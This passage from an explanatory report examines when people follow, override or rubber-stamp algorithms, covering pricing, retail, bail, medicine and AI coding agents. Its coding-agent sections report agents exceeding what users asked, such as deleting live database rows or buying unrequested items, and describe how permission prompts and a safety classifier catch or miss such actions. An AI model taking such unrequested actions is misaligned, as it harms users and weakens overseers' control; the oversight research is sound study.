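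Other recent experiments also find little evidence of a general dislike of algorithms. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, report that their 5,639 participants delegated a moral decision more often to an AI than to a person, though people may delegate such decisions to escape blame. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, had 841 participants compare human and algorithmic decision-makers that differed in the control and benefits they offered, in financial and romantic settings. Both control and benefits affected people's choices, and their relative importance depended on the setting. Schaap and colleagues also point out that some earlier studies gave participants less information about the algorithm's expertise than about the human's, which would make the algorithm look worse.

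Trust matters as well as control. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, a November 2026 survey of 289 American adults who had used AI before, asked about 45 possible uses of AI agents. People who trusted the agent more wanted it to do more, while those who expected to lose personal fulfilment wanted it to do less. In open-ended answers, many were happy for an agent to do most of the work as long as a person stayed involved, supervised it or had the final authority. The survey asked about imagined situations, so it doesn't show how people would treat an agent at work.

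### Adopting an algorithm without following it

People may agree to use an algorithm and then reject much of what it recommends. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, recorded both decisions among 23 experts who played a question-answering game with AI partners. The experts decided 387 times whether to hand a question to an AI without seeing its answer, and 1,440 times whether to accept an answer it had suggested. They missed correct suggestions in 3.7 per cent of opportunities and accepted misleading ones in 1.5 per cent, and the experts and AI together did better than either did alone. People in a pricing experiment, by contrast, did not handle the final word well.

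Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, had pairs of participants run competing firms that sold the same product to 60 simulated customers. Each firm chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Customers bought from the cheaper firm, paid no more than 4, and split evenly if the prices were equal. If both firms charged 4, each earned 120 per round. If one cut its price to 3, it earned 180 and the other earned nothing. After each round, the game had a 95 per cent chance of continuing, and each participant played five games against changing opponents.

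The algorithm had learned its strategy by playing against other algorithms in simulations. It started with a price of 4 and kept it as long as both firms charged 4. If either firm charged a different price, the algorithm charged 1 until both firms had charged 1 in the same round, and then went back to 4. Two firms that let it set their prices would therefore earn the highest possible joint profit, at their customers' expense.

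One hundred participants set prices without an algorithm. Another hundred could let an algorithm set their prices for a whole game, with no way to intervene. For the last hundred, the algorithm only recommended a price, which they could change in any round. On average, 53 per cent adopted the algorithm when its prices were binding and 82 per cent when participants could override them. Both shares fell as participants gained experience, but the gap remained.

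| Average profit per round | Both firms adopt | Only one firm adopts | Neither adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding prices | 120 each | Adopter 57, rival 95 | 50 each |
| Recommended prices | 69 each | Adopter 61, rival 61 | 70 each |

When both firms adopted the algorithm, the right to override it cut their profits from 120 to 69. When it recommended a price of 4, participants charged that price 50 to 79 per cent of the time, depending on the game. When it recommended 1, they charged more in 32 to 43 per cent of cases. Charging more prolonged the price war, though it may seem conciliatory. The algorithm kept recommending 1 until both firms charged 1 at the same time, so if one charged 1 and the other charged 3, it recommended 1 again. Normann and colleagues suggest that people accepted the algorithm in principle but rejected individual recommendations that looked costly.

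Because the cheaper firm sells to all 60 customers, the average profit per firm is about 30 times the lower of the two prices. Over all five games, that comes to about 83 per round without an algorithm, 89 with binding prices and 66 with recommended ones. In the last game, the figures were 94, 82 and 67. The right to override attracted the most users but produced the lowest profits. Customers benefited, so a competition authority would probably welcome the overrides, even though shareholders would regret them.

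Participants had a reason to refuse binding prices besides attachment to control. A firm that has handed over its prices can't respond if its rival exploits the algorithm. Some rivals undercut it at 3, charged 1 in the next round to restore cooperation, and then started again. They earned 180 and 30 in alternate rounds, an average of 105, which is less than the 120 from cooperating, but the algorithm's user averaged only 15. This happened in 44 of the 127 games in which only one firm had adopted binding prices, and Normann and colleagues attribute it to a wish to outdo the opponent. Adopting binding prices still earned more on average than refusing them, whatever the rival did, but the risk of being exploited probably accounts for part of the gap in adoption.

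### Vending machines and clearance sales

At work, people can also depart from an algorithm's advice because following it makes their job harder. For *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi developed an algorithm that chose which drinks to stock in vending machines in and around Tokyo, updating its choices each week using sales data. The algorithm increased revenue in simulations but not in a field experiment, because on average the workers didn't follow it, according to a summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (2023).

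The workers' main reason for not following the algorithm's advice was the extra work rather than distrust, according to another summary from HKUST (2022), even though they had a financial incentive to increase sales. A worker who already had the final word over a machine's contents would gain nothing from a formal right to refuse the advice. To get more workers to follow it, the company would have had to make the changes easier or pay for the time the changes took.

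Kawaguchi also tried feeding the workers' own sales forecasts into the algorithm. This made them slightly more willing to follow it, and the approach worked better for workers with more experience and discretion, according to HKUST. Having a say in the recommendation helped even though it gave the workers no new right to refuse. This resembles the arrangement where the shop's buyer reports what she knows and the software recalculates, except that the drinks workers could still leave the old cans in the machine.

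The fashion retailer Zara got its managers to follow an algorithm's recommendations more often without changing anyone's authority. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examines the software, which recommends price cuts during Zara's clearance sales. In a 2008 pilot, it had raised clearance revenue by 5.8 per cent. Zara gave its country managers the final word and expected them to follow the software willingly, because their pay rose with revenue.

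In the winter sale of 2010, managers responsible for countries where Zara owned the shops followed 61.0 per cent of the software's price recommendations. They had to use the software but could override it. Franchise managers, who were free to ignore it, followed 46.4 per cent. The managers with more freedom followed the software less, but their freedom may not be the reason. The managers for Zara's own shops all set their prices at its Spanish headquarters, where colleagues may have influenced them.

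Both groups still followed an old rule of thumb, which was to cut a price if the stock looked likely to outlast the sale. The software aimed for the highest revenue, which can mean leaving some clothes unsold. Often it recommended no change and the manager cut the price anyway. The median weekly cut was zero in the software's recommendations and about 20 per cent in the managers' decisions. Each extra week that a group of products would take to sell out raised the probability of an override by about one percentage point.

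Zara tried to correct this by changing what managers saw on screen. In summer 2011 it added a revenue score, the revenue from the sale divided by the full-price value of the stock at the start. This had no clear effect, perhaps because managers didn't know whether a score of 43, say, was good. In summer 2012 Zara added the manager's own score for the same week and product group a year earlier. Adherence among franchise managers then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers of Zara's own shops.

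The estimate needs some caution, because Zara changed the screens for everyone at once. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca used the managers of Zara's own shops as the comparison group, so anything else that affected only franchises in 2012 would distort the result. They also report that adherence rose by 15.3 points among the quarter of franchise managers who had followed the software least, and fell by 4.7 points among the quarter who had followed it most. Some of both changes would probably have happened without the new screen, since people with an unusually low or high figure in one period tend to be closer to the average in the next. But this tendency can't easily explain the rise in the overall average.

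The managers could overrule the software both before and after the change, so having that right can't explain why adherence rose. This right may have helped to get the software into use. After that, the managers seem to have needed a way to see that the old rule was costing them revenue.

### The people on the receiving end

The people a decision affects may object to an algorithm even if the person who uses it is happy to delegate. *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) studied this in a game in which one participant could lend money to another, who then decided whether to repay. Borrowers repaid less often if the lender had delegated the decision to lend. The drop was larger if the lender had delegated to an algorithm than to a person, although the borrower faced the same financial incentives in both cases. Lenders were more willing to delegate to the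 algorithm than to a person.

Borrowers said that a lender who delegated seemed to have made little effort and been little involved. A small-business lender that automates its approvals might therefore save on staff but lose some of the saving to missed repayments. If borrowers care about effort, having a person sign off on the algorithm's decision may not restore much goodwill unless borrowers believe that person looked at their case. The game did not test this kind of sign-off, since it compared direct lending with delegation.

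But people don't always want another person's attention. The warehouse workers at Alibaba preferred a machine's assignments to a supervisor's, and a borrower who expects a loan officer to be prejudiced might feel the same way. An organisation would have to find out what worries the people affected by its decisions before it could know whether giving a person the final word would reassure them.

### How much accuracy is adoption worth?

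Suppose a chain of shops has 100 buyers who each make the same number of decisions and can choose whether to use decision-making software. Buyers are right 60% of the time on their own, and the software is right 80% of the time. If its decisions are binding, 40 buyers agree to use it. That number rises to 80 if they can adjust its decisions, but their adjustments make the decisions less accurate.

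| Arrangement | Buyers who use the software | Correct decisions in 100 when they use it | Correct decisions in 100 across the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | 40 | 80 | 68.0 |
| Adjustable, with small losses | 80 | 76 | 72.8 |
| Adjustable, at the break-even point | 80 | 70 | 68.0 |
| Adjustable, with larger losses | 80 | 66 | 64.8 |

The right to adjust is worth having as long as the software stays right more than 70 times in 100 after the buyers have changed its decisions. At exactly 70, twice as many buyers get half the benefit, so the gain in adoption and the loss of accuracy cancel out. More generally, adjustments can destroy this share of the algorithm's advantage over unaided people before the right to adjust stops paying:

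1 − (share who use it when it is binding) ÷ (share who use it when they can adjust it)

In the first experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, allowing limited adjustments raised the model's use from 32 to 76 per cent. The adjustments could therefore have destroyed up to 58 per cent of the model's advantage before cancelling out the benefit of greater use. In the second experiment, use rose from 47 to 70 per cent, so the break-even loss was about 33 per cent. The errors in the third experiment suggest that limited adjustments destroyed none of the advantage and unlimited ones about a third. A firm with similar staff and a similar task should therefore allow limited adjustments, while unlimited ones might only break even. This comparison is rough because it combines different groups of people.

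The formula assumes that each person's result depends only on their own choices, so it would not work for the pricing experiment, where one firm's override also lowered its rival's profits. It also assumes that adjustments do harm, but where people have useful private information, the right to adjust can raise both adoption and accuracy.

The chain might also order its buyers to use the software unchanged. If all 100 obeyed, they would be right 80 times in 100, and letting them adjust its decisions would lower that figure to 76. But some might quietly carry on as before, as the vending-machine workers did. If adjustments cause only small losses, the voluntary arrangement gets 72.8 decisions in 100 right, so the order would do better only if more than 64 of the 100 buyers obeyed it.

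## Why do people with the final word so often approve without checking?

In the last example, buyers made the software's decisions worse by changing too many of them. Other people with the final word approve almost everything the algorithm proposes. In Aghion and Tirole's model, approving can be sensible for a superior who hasn't looked into a proposal. But an organisation often keeps a person in charge to stop a rare, serious mistake, and she won't stop it if she no longer reads what she approves.

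### One bad item in a thousand

Suppose a reviewer approves 200 payments a day, and one in every thousand is bad. On average, she meets a bad one every five working days. Reading a payment properly takes her a minute, which costs her employer 50p in wages. When she reads, she spots 90 per cent of the bad payments but also wrongly refuses 1 per cent of the good ones.

| In a week of 1,000 payments | She reads every one | She approves everything |
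|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading | 16 hours 40 minutes | None |
| Bad payments stopped | 0.9 | 0 |
| Good payments refused | 10 | 0 |
| Correct decisions | 990 | 999 |

The reviewer is right more often if she approves every payment without reading it. If she does read them, she wrongly refuses about 11 payments for each bad one she stops, so most of the colleagues who complain about a delayed payment will be right. Stopping each bad payment costs her employer about £560 in wages, on top of the delays from the wrong refusals. That is worth it if a bad payment loses £50,000, but not if it loses £100.

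Her incentive to check is weaker than her employer's, because she bears all the tedium and usually little of the loss. Her experience also makes checking seem less necessary than it is. If she approves a day's payments unread, there is an 82 per cent chance that none of them is bad. When one is, the damage may appear months later, and nobody may connect it with her. If she did this for a working year of 220 days, she would let through 44 bad payments. If her employer traced one in ten of them back to her, she would hear of four or five mistakes in 44,000 approvals.

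A better algorithm gives the reviewer less reason to check, because fewer of the payments she sees are bad. If only one in 10,000 is bad, each one she stops costs about £5,600 in wages. Athey and colleagues' model predicts a similar fall in effort.

The same reasoning doesn't apply where people often disagree with the algorithm. The bail judges on the American east coast overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain, so they had no reason to assume the next one would be fine.

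### Permission requests from coding agents

An AI coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask users for approval by default before most such actions. A long task can involve dozens or hundreds of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported in August that users approved 97 per cent of them, up from 93 per cent in March, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presented for tasks.

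Approving 97 per cent of requests doesn't prove that users were careless. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a reviewer who refused every dangerous command and no others would approve 99.9 per cent. Users refused 30 in a thousand, so they must have read some of the requests.

The difference between commands and plans is more revealing, but it could arise even if users aren't careless. A user knows what she wants the agent to build, so she can often see within seconds that a plan is wrong, but she may not know whether a command is safe. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent hasn't started building yet.

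Even a careful reader can't always tell what a request will do. The command *python3 setup.py*, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which gives this example, analysed 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, with some overlap, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

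Many Claude Code users also gave up the right to approve commands. By June 2026, about half of those who ran it from the command line had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they handle requests for approval. The 107 survey respondents could choose several answers: 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed them, and 21 per cent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

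But 77 per cent said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This is a reasonable way to ration attention, but it works only if dangerous requests look dangerous. If the payments reviewer could tell at a glance which tenth of the payments contained nine-tenths of the bad ones, and read only that tenth, she would read about a ninth as many payments for each bad one she stopped.

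### A planted command

Surveys can't show whether people who say they read requests would notice a dangerous one. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one.

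Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier, a separate model that judges whether an action is safe, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. People stopped only six commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943.

Testers stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This fits the idea that each harmless prompt makes people pay less attention to the next. But testers who click quickly see more prompts, so some of the fall may be because those who reached 50 were less careful from the start. The classifier's rate didn't change with the length of the session.

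Developers may be more careful than the testers, who had no work of their own to lose. But people usually try harder when they know someone is evaluating them. Even if developers caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

People did much better in an experiment where bad requests were common. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of these. The rarity of errors could explain why the earlier figure was only 13.6 per cent, but the tasks and the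 people also differed, and Yan's prompts described each action in plain language.

But rarity and fatigue can't be the whole explanation. For some of Yan's participants, a model automatically approved eight legitimate actions, leaving ten requests to review, seven of which went too far. These participants blocked 53.9 per cent of the seven, so a shorter list with a higher share of bad requests didn't make them stricter.

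Other participants set rules in advance for categories of action, such as spending money, and mostly chose to decide each time. They saw about 11 requests on average and approved two-thirds of the excessive ones that reached them, compared with 40 per cent among participants who had to decide on all 18 actions. The comparison is less reliable because Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later, without random assignment. Participants may also have liked some of the excessive actions. Of the 34 who had to decide on every action, 30 allowed the assistant to ring the airport and confirm a flight.

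An employer can plant bad items too. One planted payment a day would raise the number of bad payments our reviewer sees from one a week to six. She would find out the same day whether she had missed one, and her employer would learn how often she catches bad payments, which her approval rate can't show.

### Approval passes to a classifier

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made automated review, which it calls auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In October it announced that auto mode would also become the default in most other Claude apps on those plans, and promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing their organisations' default. By early December, auto mode was the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

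In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. After a block, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. So the classifier has the final word on most actions it reviews, but people keep authority over the system because users can change the mode and administrators can disable it. Users who had never chosen a mode got a notice that theirs would change, so many probably gave up their right of approval without deciding to.

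The new arrangement may also prevent more harm in real use. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the level of deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the tester study's, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also depend on how readily the safety systems flag harmless sessions in each mode.

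The classifier has to infer what the user agreed to, which a careful user already knows. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. A request to tidy up a proposed change, for instance, doesn't necessarily include permission to overwrite its history.

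Anthropic therefore wrote in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for people who check every action carefully. The August study suggests that few people do, but Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### From approving to stepping in

A user can also supervise an agent by letting it run and interrupting when it goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers a period when manual approval was still the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Users with about ten sessions interrupted 5 per cent of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), while more experienced users interrupted around 9 per cent.

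In Anthropic's interpretation, experienced users still oversee agents, but they now step in when necessary instead of approving each step. This is plausible, and 69 per cent of respondents in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents. But it is much harder to tell whether users who work this way catch as many mistakes as they would by approving each step.

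The interruption rate misses some interventions by new users, because someone who approves each step can refuse a bad command without interrupting anything. If the count included refusals, the total number of interventions might not rise with experience.

The change in approval mode is also unlikely to explain the whole rise in interruptions. Suppose experience has no effect of its own and all sessions have the same number of turns. Automatic approval rises from 20 to 40 per cent of sessions, and the average share of turns interrupted rises from 5 to 9 per cent. To produce that rise, users would have to interrupt 1 per cent of turns when they approve each step and 21 per cent when approval is automatic, which is a very large gap. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges.

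Users' reasons for interrupting don't suggest much safety checking either. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 per cent of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some came because users had enough help to carry on alone. If these shares also hold for experienced users, those users interrupt to give context or corrections in about three turns in 100.

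Two other findings fit the interpretation less well. Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff apparently stepped in less because the agent needed less help. jellyfishresearch's *AI Agent Autonomy*, using data from a software vendor, found low supervision in more than 80 per cent of long-running turns, where stepping in would matter most.

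The most experienced users in the February study are also unusual. The study included only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. These users may have been more willing from the beginning to let an agent run.

Stepping in has the same limitation as the late veto in the car-parts shop, because it comes after the agent has acted. This may be good enough for most actions. In a separate sample of actions by agents that outside developers had built on Claude, Anthropic judged that only 0.8 per cent, such as sending an email to a customer, were irreversible. At that rate, 200 actions a day would still include one or two that nobody could undo.

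### Reviewers of finished code

Programmers usually review a change before it becomes part of a shared project. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes written by AI agents in public projects during the first seven months of 2025. The reviewers approved 30.1 per cent of the changes in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8 per cent in the later half. Between the tenth of reviews done with the least experience and the tenth done with the most, approvals rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent, and comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

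Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But reviewers who find nothing wrong have less to comment on, so justified trust would produce the same pattern. Reviewers hadn't become less strict in general, since approval of code written by people fell in the same projects. The agents' code may still have improved, and the study didn't measure its quality.

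Even the most experienced reviewers approved well under half of the changes, compared with 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. Reviewers can read and test a finished change, and they presumably find faults often enough to keep looking.

### Does a better algorithm make reviewers less careful?

In a 2022 experiment reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua varied the algorithm's accuracy to see how reviewers would respond. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview. The job was in software, and they had to select candidates only for their maths ability. The applications came from an international survey of adults that included a maths test, so Dell'Acqua could check every decision. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

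Some recruiters had no algorithm, while others had one that was right about 75 or 85 per cent of the time. Those with an algorithm knew how accurate it was, and they practised with it and got feedback before the 32 applications that counted. The table leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| | No algorithm | 75 per cent accurate | 85 per cent accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 |
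| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |

Recruiters with the better algorithm spent 11 seconds less on each application than those with the worse one, and followed its advice more often. But they spent about as long as recruiters who had no algorithm, so the worse algorithm seems to have made people look harder, rather than the better one making them less careful. Dell'Acqua also measured effort by how often recruiters clicked to see more of an application, which didn't clearly differ between the groups.

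The paper's best-known result is that recruiters did better with the worse algorithm. Their share of correct decisions was one percentage point higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference was clearer on a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence, but it was still on the border of statistical significance.

A more basic objection, from Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*, is that recruiters who used the better algorithm were right only 74 per cent of the time, although the algorithm would have been right 85 per cent of the time by itself. They would have done better by approving every recommendation without reading the application. Collins also points out that the descriptions of the two algorithms differed in wording as well as accuracy. One had performed "very well" and the other "well", for example, so it isn't clear which difference the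 recruiters responded to. Collins expects a repeat of the experiment to reproduce the effect on time, but not the effect on accuracy.

Another group of recruiters had an algorithm that was always right, and were told that it was more than 99 per cent accurate. They still rejected about 15 per cent of its recommendations. They had seen only a few dozen applications, and may have felt that a firm wouldn't pay them to agree with a machine. A developer who has approved hundreds of harmless commands and wants to get on with her work is instead under pressure to approve.

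## Who is blamed for a wrong decision, and how does that change what people do?

A person who makes a wrong decision can point to an algorithm's recommendation as an excuse if she followed it, but not if she overruled it. A recommendation may therefore change what she does even if she learns nothing new from it. Researchers can rarely observe this effect because most organisations introduce an algorithm's predictions and recommendations together, though Kentucky introduced them separately.

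### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

In the spring of 2011, court officers in Kentucky phoned judges within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail and described the case. The judge then decided within a few minutes whether the defendant had to post money bail to be released. The officer could also mention the defendant's risk level, without giving the score behind it. A checklist gave each defendant 0 to 24 points for factors such as earlier convictions and missed court dates. Up to 5 points counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high.

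From 8 June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change the points system. A judge who disagreed only had to give the officer a reason, and "flight risk" was enough.

Albright used this change to study about 131,000 cases. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, from a base of 31 per cent. Judges already had access to the risk levels, which suggests that they responded to the recommendation itself and not only to the prediction.

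Albright then looked at defendants close to the cut-off. Someone with 13 points is about as risky as someone with 14, but only defendants with 13 got the recommendation. Those with 14 also carried a "high risk" label and were more likely to have a previous felony conviction. These differences existed before the law too, so Albright subtracted the gap between the two groups before the law from the gap after it.

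| Gap in release without money bail, in percentage points | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between moderate and high risk | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Between low and moderate risk | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

Among defendants with 14 points, judges released 16 per cent without money bail, so a change of 6.2 percentage points is an increase of about 40 per cent.

The law also made it compulsory to discuss the risk level, so some judges may have started hearing it only in June. The second row of the table allows for this. Low- and moderate-risk defendants got the same recommendation, so the gap between them should have grown only if more judges were hearing the levels. Before the law, the gap was about 80 per cent of its later size, which suggests that judges already used the levels in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for the other 20 per cent, the estimated effect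 of the recommendation is 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30 to 40 per cent. This range doesn't include sampling error, which matters because Albright had less than three months of data from before the law.

A simpler check, limited to defendants who faced only a minor charge and had no points on the risk score, gives a similar result. A judge learns almost nothing new from a "low risk" label on such a defendant, yet release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent.

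### Blame or something simpler?

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protects the judge. In the model, judges care only about their reputations, and a judge releases a defendant without money bail if

*p* × *M* < *q* × *D*

Here *p* is the probability that the defendant misbehaves after release, and *M* is the blame the judge would then receive. *q* is the probability that money bail would keep the defendant in jail, and *D* is the burden on the judge of having jailed someone. Suppose *p* is 0.2, *M* is 4, *q* is 0.5 and *D* is 1. The judge's expected burden is 0.8 (*p* × *M*) for release and 0.5 (*q* × *D*) for money bail, so the judge sets money bail. If a recommendation to release halves the blame, the expected burden of release falls to 0.4 and the judge releases the defendant, even though the estimated risk hasn't changed. Albright told McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*,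 that some of the blame for a lenient choice may pass to the legislature.

The Kentucky results are good evidence that recommendations do more than convey predictions, but weaker evidence about blame, because other explanations also fit. The judges may have anchored on the recommendation, meaning they started from the suggested answer and didn't move far enough from it. They may have wanted to avoid giving a reason, even a two-word one. Or they may have respected the law as a statement of how much risk the state was willing to accept.

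Albright's direct evidence for the blame explanation is anecdotal. For example, judges in New York said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. The protection from blame can't have been very strong in Kentucky, because the median judge there still overruled the recommendation about two-thirds of the time, according to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*.

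Elections provide a better test of whether judges follow an algorithm because of blame or because of anchoring. Anchoring should be about equally strong from month to month, but blame matters more to a judge when voters are about to decide whether she keeps her job. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) compared bail judges who were up for re-election with colleagues who weren't. Just before the vote, the judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and they returned to their usual behaviour shortly afterwards.

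This fits the blame explanation well. An election opponent can more easily attack a judge for freeing a dangerous man against the algorithm's advice than for jailing a harmless one. But judges facing an election might have become stricter with high-risk defendants even if no algorithm had flagged them, so the recommendation may not explain the whole change. Also, only 17 of the 55 judges in the study were up for re-election.

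The extra detentions had little effect on pretrial misconduct. This isn't conclusive, because the algorithm recommended detention in only a fifth of the 38,953 cases Angelova and colleagues studied, so a modest benefit in those cases would be hard to detect in the overall rate. Still, public scrutiny made judges follow the algorithm more but didn't noticeably improve their decisions. The same judge may therefore be too willing to overrule an algorithm one year and too reluctant the next, depending on public scrutiny.

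### Doctors who disagree with AI

In medicine, the person who makes the final decision may have to defend it to a jury. Few malpractice cases involving AI have reached a public verdict, so researchers ask members of the public to act as jurors in invented cases.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. In one of the two cases, a brain bleed, 56 per cent sided with the patient when no AI was involved. Half did when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed.

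The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the case. Jurors judged her most harshly when she had overruled a correct warning from the AI, and they were only slightly more lenient when she had agreed with a mistaken AI than when she had used none. Knowing how often the AI was wrong made them more lenient. When both she and the AI had missed a bleed, telling jurors what share of the AI's all-clear results were wrong reduced the proportion siding with the patient from a half to a third.

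How the radiologist reached her decision also affected whether jurors blamed her. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a 2026 experiment with 282 mock jurors, again about a brain bleed that the AI had flagged and the radiologist had dismissed. Nearly 75 per cent found that she had failed in her duty of care if she looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53 per cent if she had also read it beforehand by herself. The extra reading did not change the outcome for the patient, so jurors were apparently giving her credit for the effort, or for having formed her own opinion first.

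A hospital could use this result to protect its staff, but the extra reading takes time. It is easier for a radiologist to protect herself by going along with the AI. Suppose she is 99 per cent sure that a flag is a false alarm. If she dismisses 100 flags like this, she will miss about one real case, and a jury will probably hold it against her. If she orders a further scan each time, 99 patients have a scan they didn't need, but she faces no penalty. The further scans may be worth it for a brain bleed and a waste of money for something minor, but she has an incentive to order them in both cases. In Penn State's account, Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, similarly complains that disagreeing with AI has become too expensive for radiologists and that patients bear the consequences.

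In both of these experiments, the AI had correctly found something that the radiologist dismissed. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) used a case with a less obvious right answer. A doctor gives a woman with ovarian cancer either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one, and the treatment harms her. The hospital's AI had recommended either that dose or the other one. Participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same choice. The participants included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, whereas American courts use juries.

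| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI recommended | American public | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Unusual | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Unusual | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | Standard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints one of the German doctors' ratings as 60.07, but its other figures imply 6.07.)

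Americans rated the doctor's decision about 0.4 points higher when the AI had recommended it, whether the dose was standard or unusual. Every group gave its lowest rating to the doctor who overruled the AI to give an unusual dose. German doctors rated the unusual dose as highly as the standard one if the AI had recommended the unusual dose.

A doctor is fairly free to accept or reject an AI's recommendation of an unusual treatment, since all three groups judged the two choices about equally reasonable. She has a strong reason to agree when the AI recommends the usual treatment. The differences are modest, though, and even the lowest rating is above the middle of the scale. Tacconelli and colleagues also tested only one story, and they excluded nearly half of the American participants for not finishing or for failing attention checks.

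All three experiments begin after a patient has been harmed, but a doctor deciding whether to overrule an AI also has to consider how likely harm is. If she has good reason to think the AI is wrong, overruling it may still be her safest choice, because a patient who recovers is unlikely to sue.

### The moral crumple zone

Some people who are nominally in charge of an automated system have little control over what it does but still take the blame when it fails. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares them to the part of a car that is built to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

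One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot switched off and two junior pilots had to fly the plane themselves. They had spent most of their careers in Airbus planes, where pilots monitor the controls more than they use them. One pulled the nose up when he needed to lower it, and the plane stalled.

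The design made this mistake harder to correct. Neither pilot could feel through his own controls what the other was doing. When the nose had risen far enough, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the reading became valid and the warning started again.

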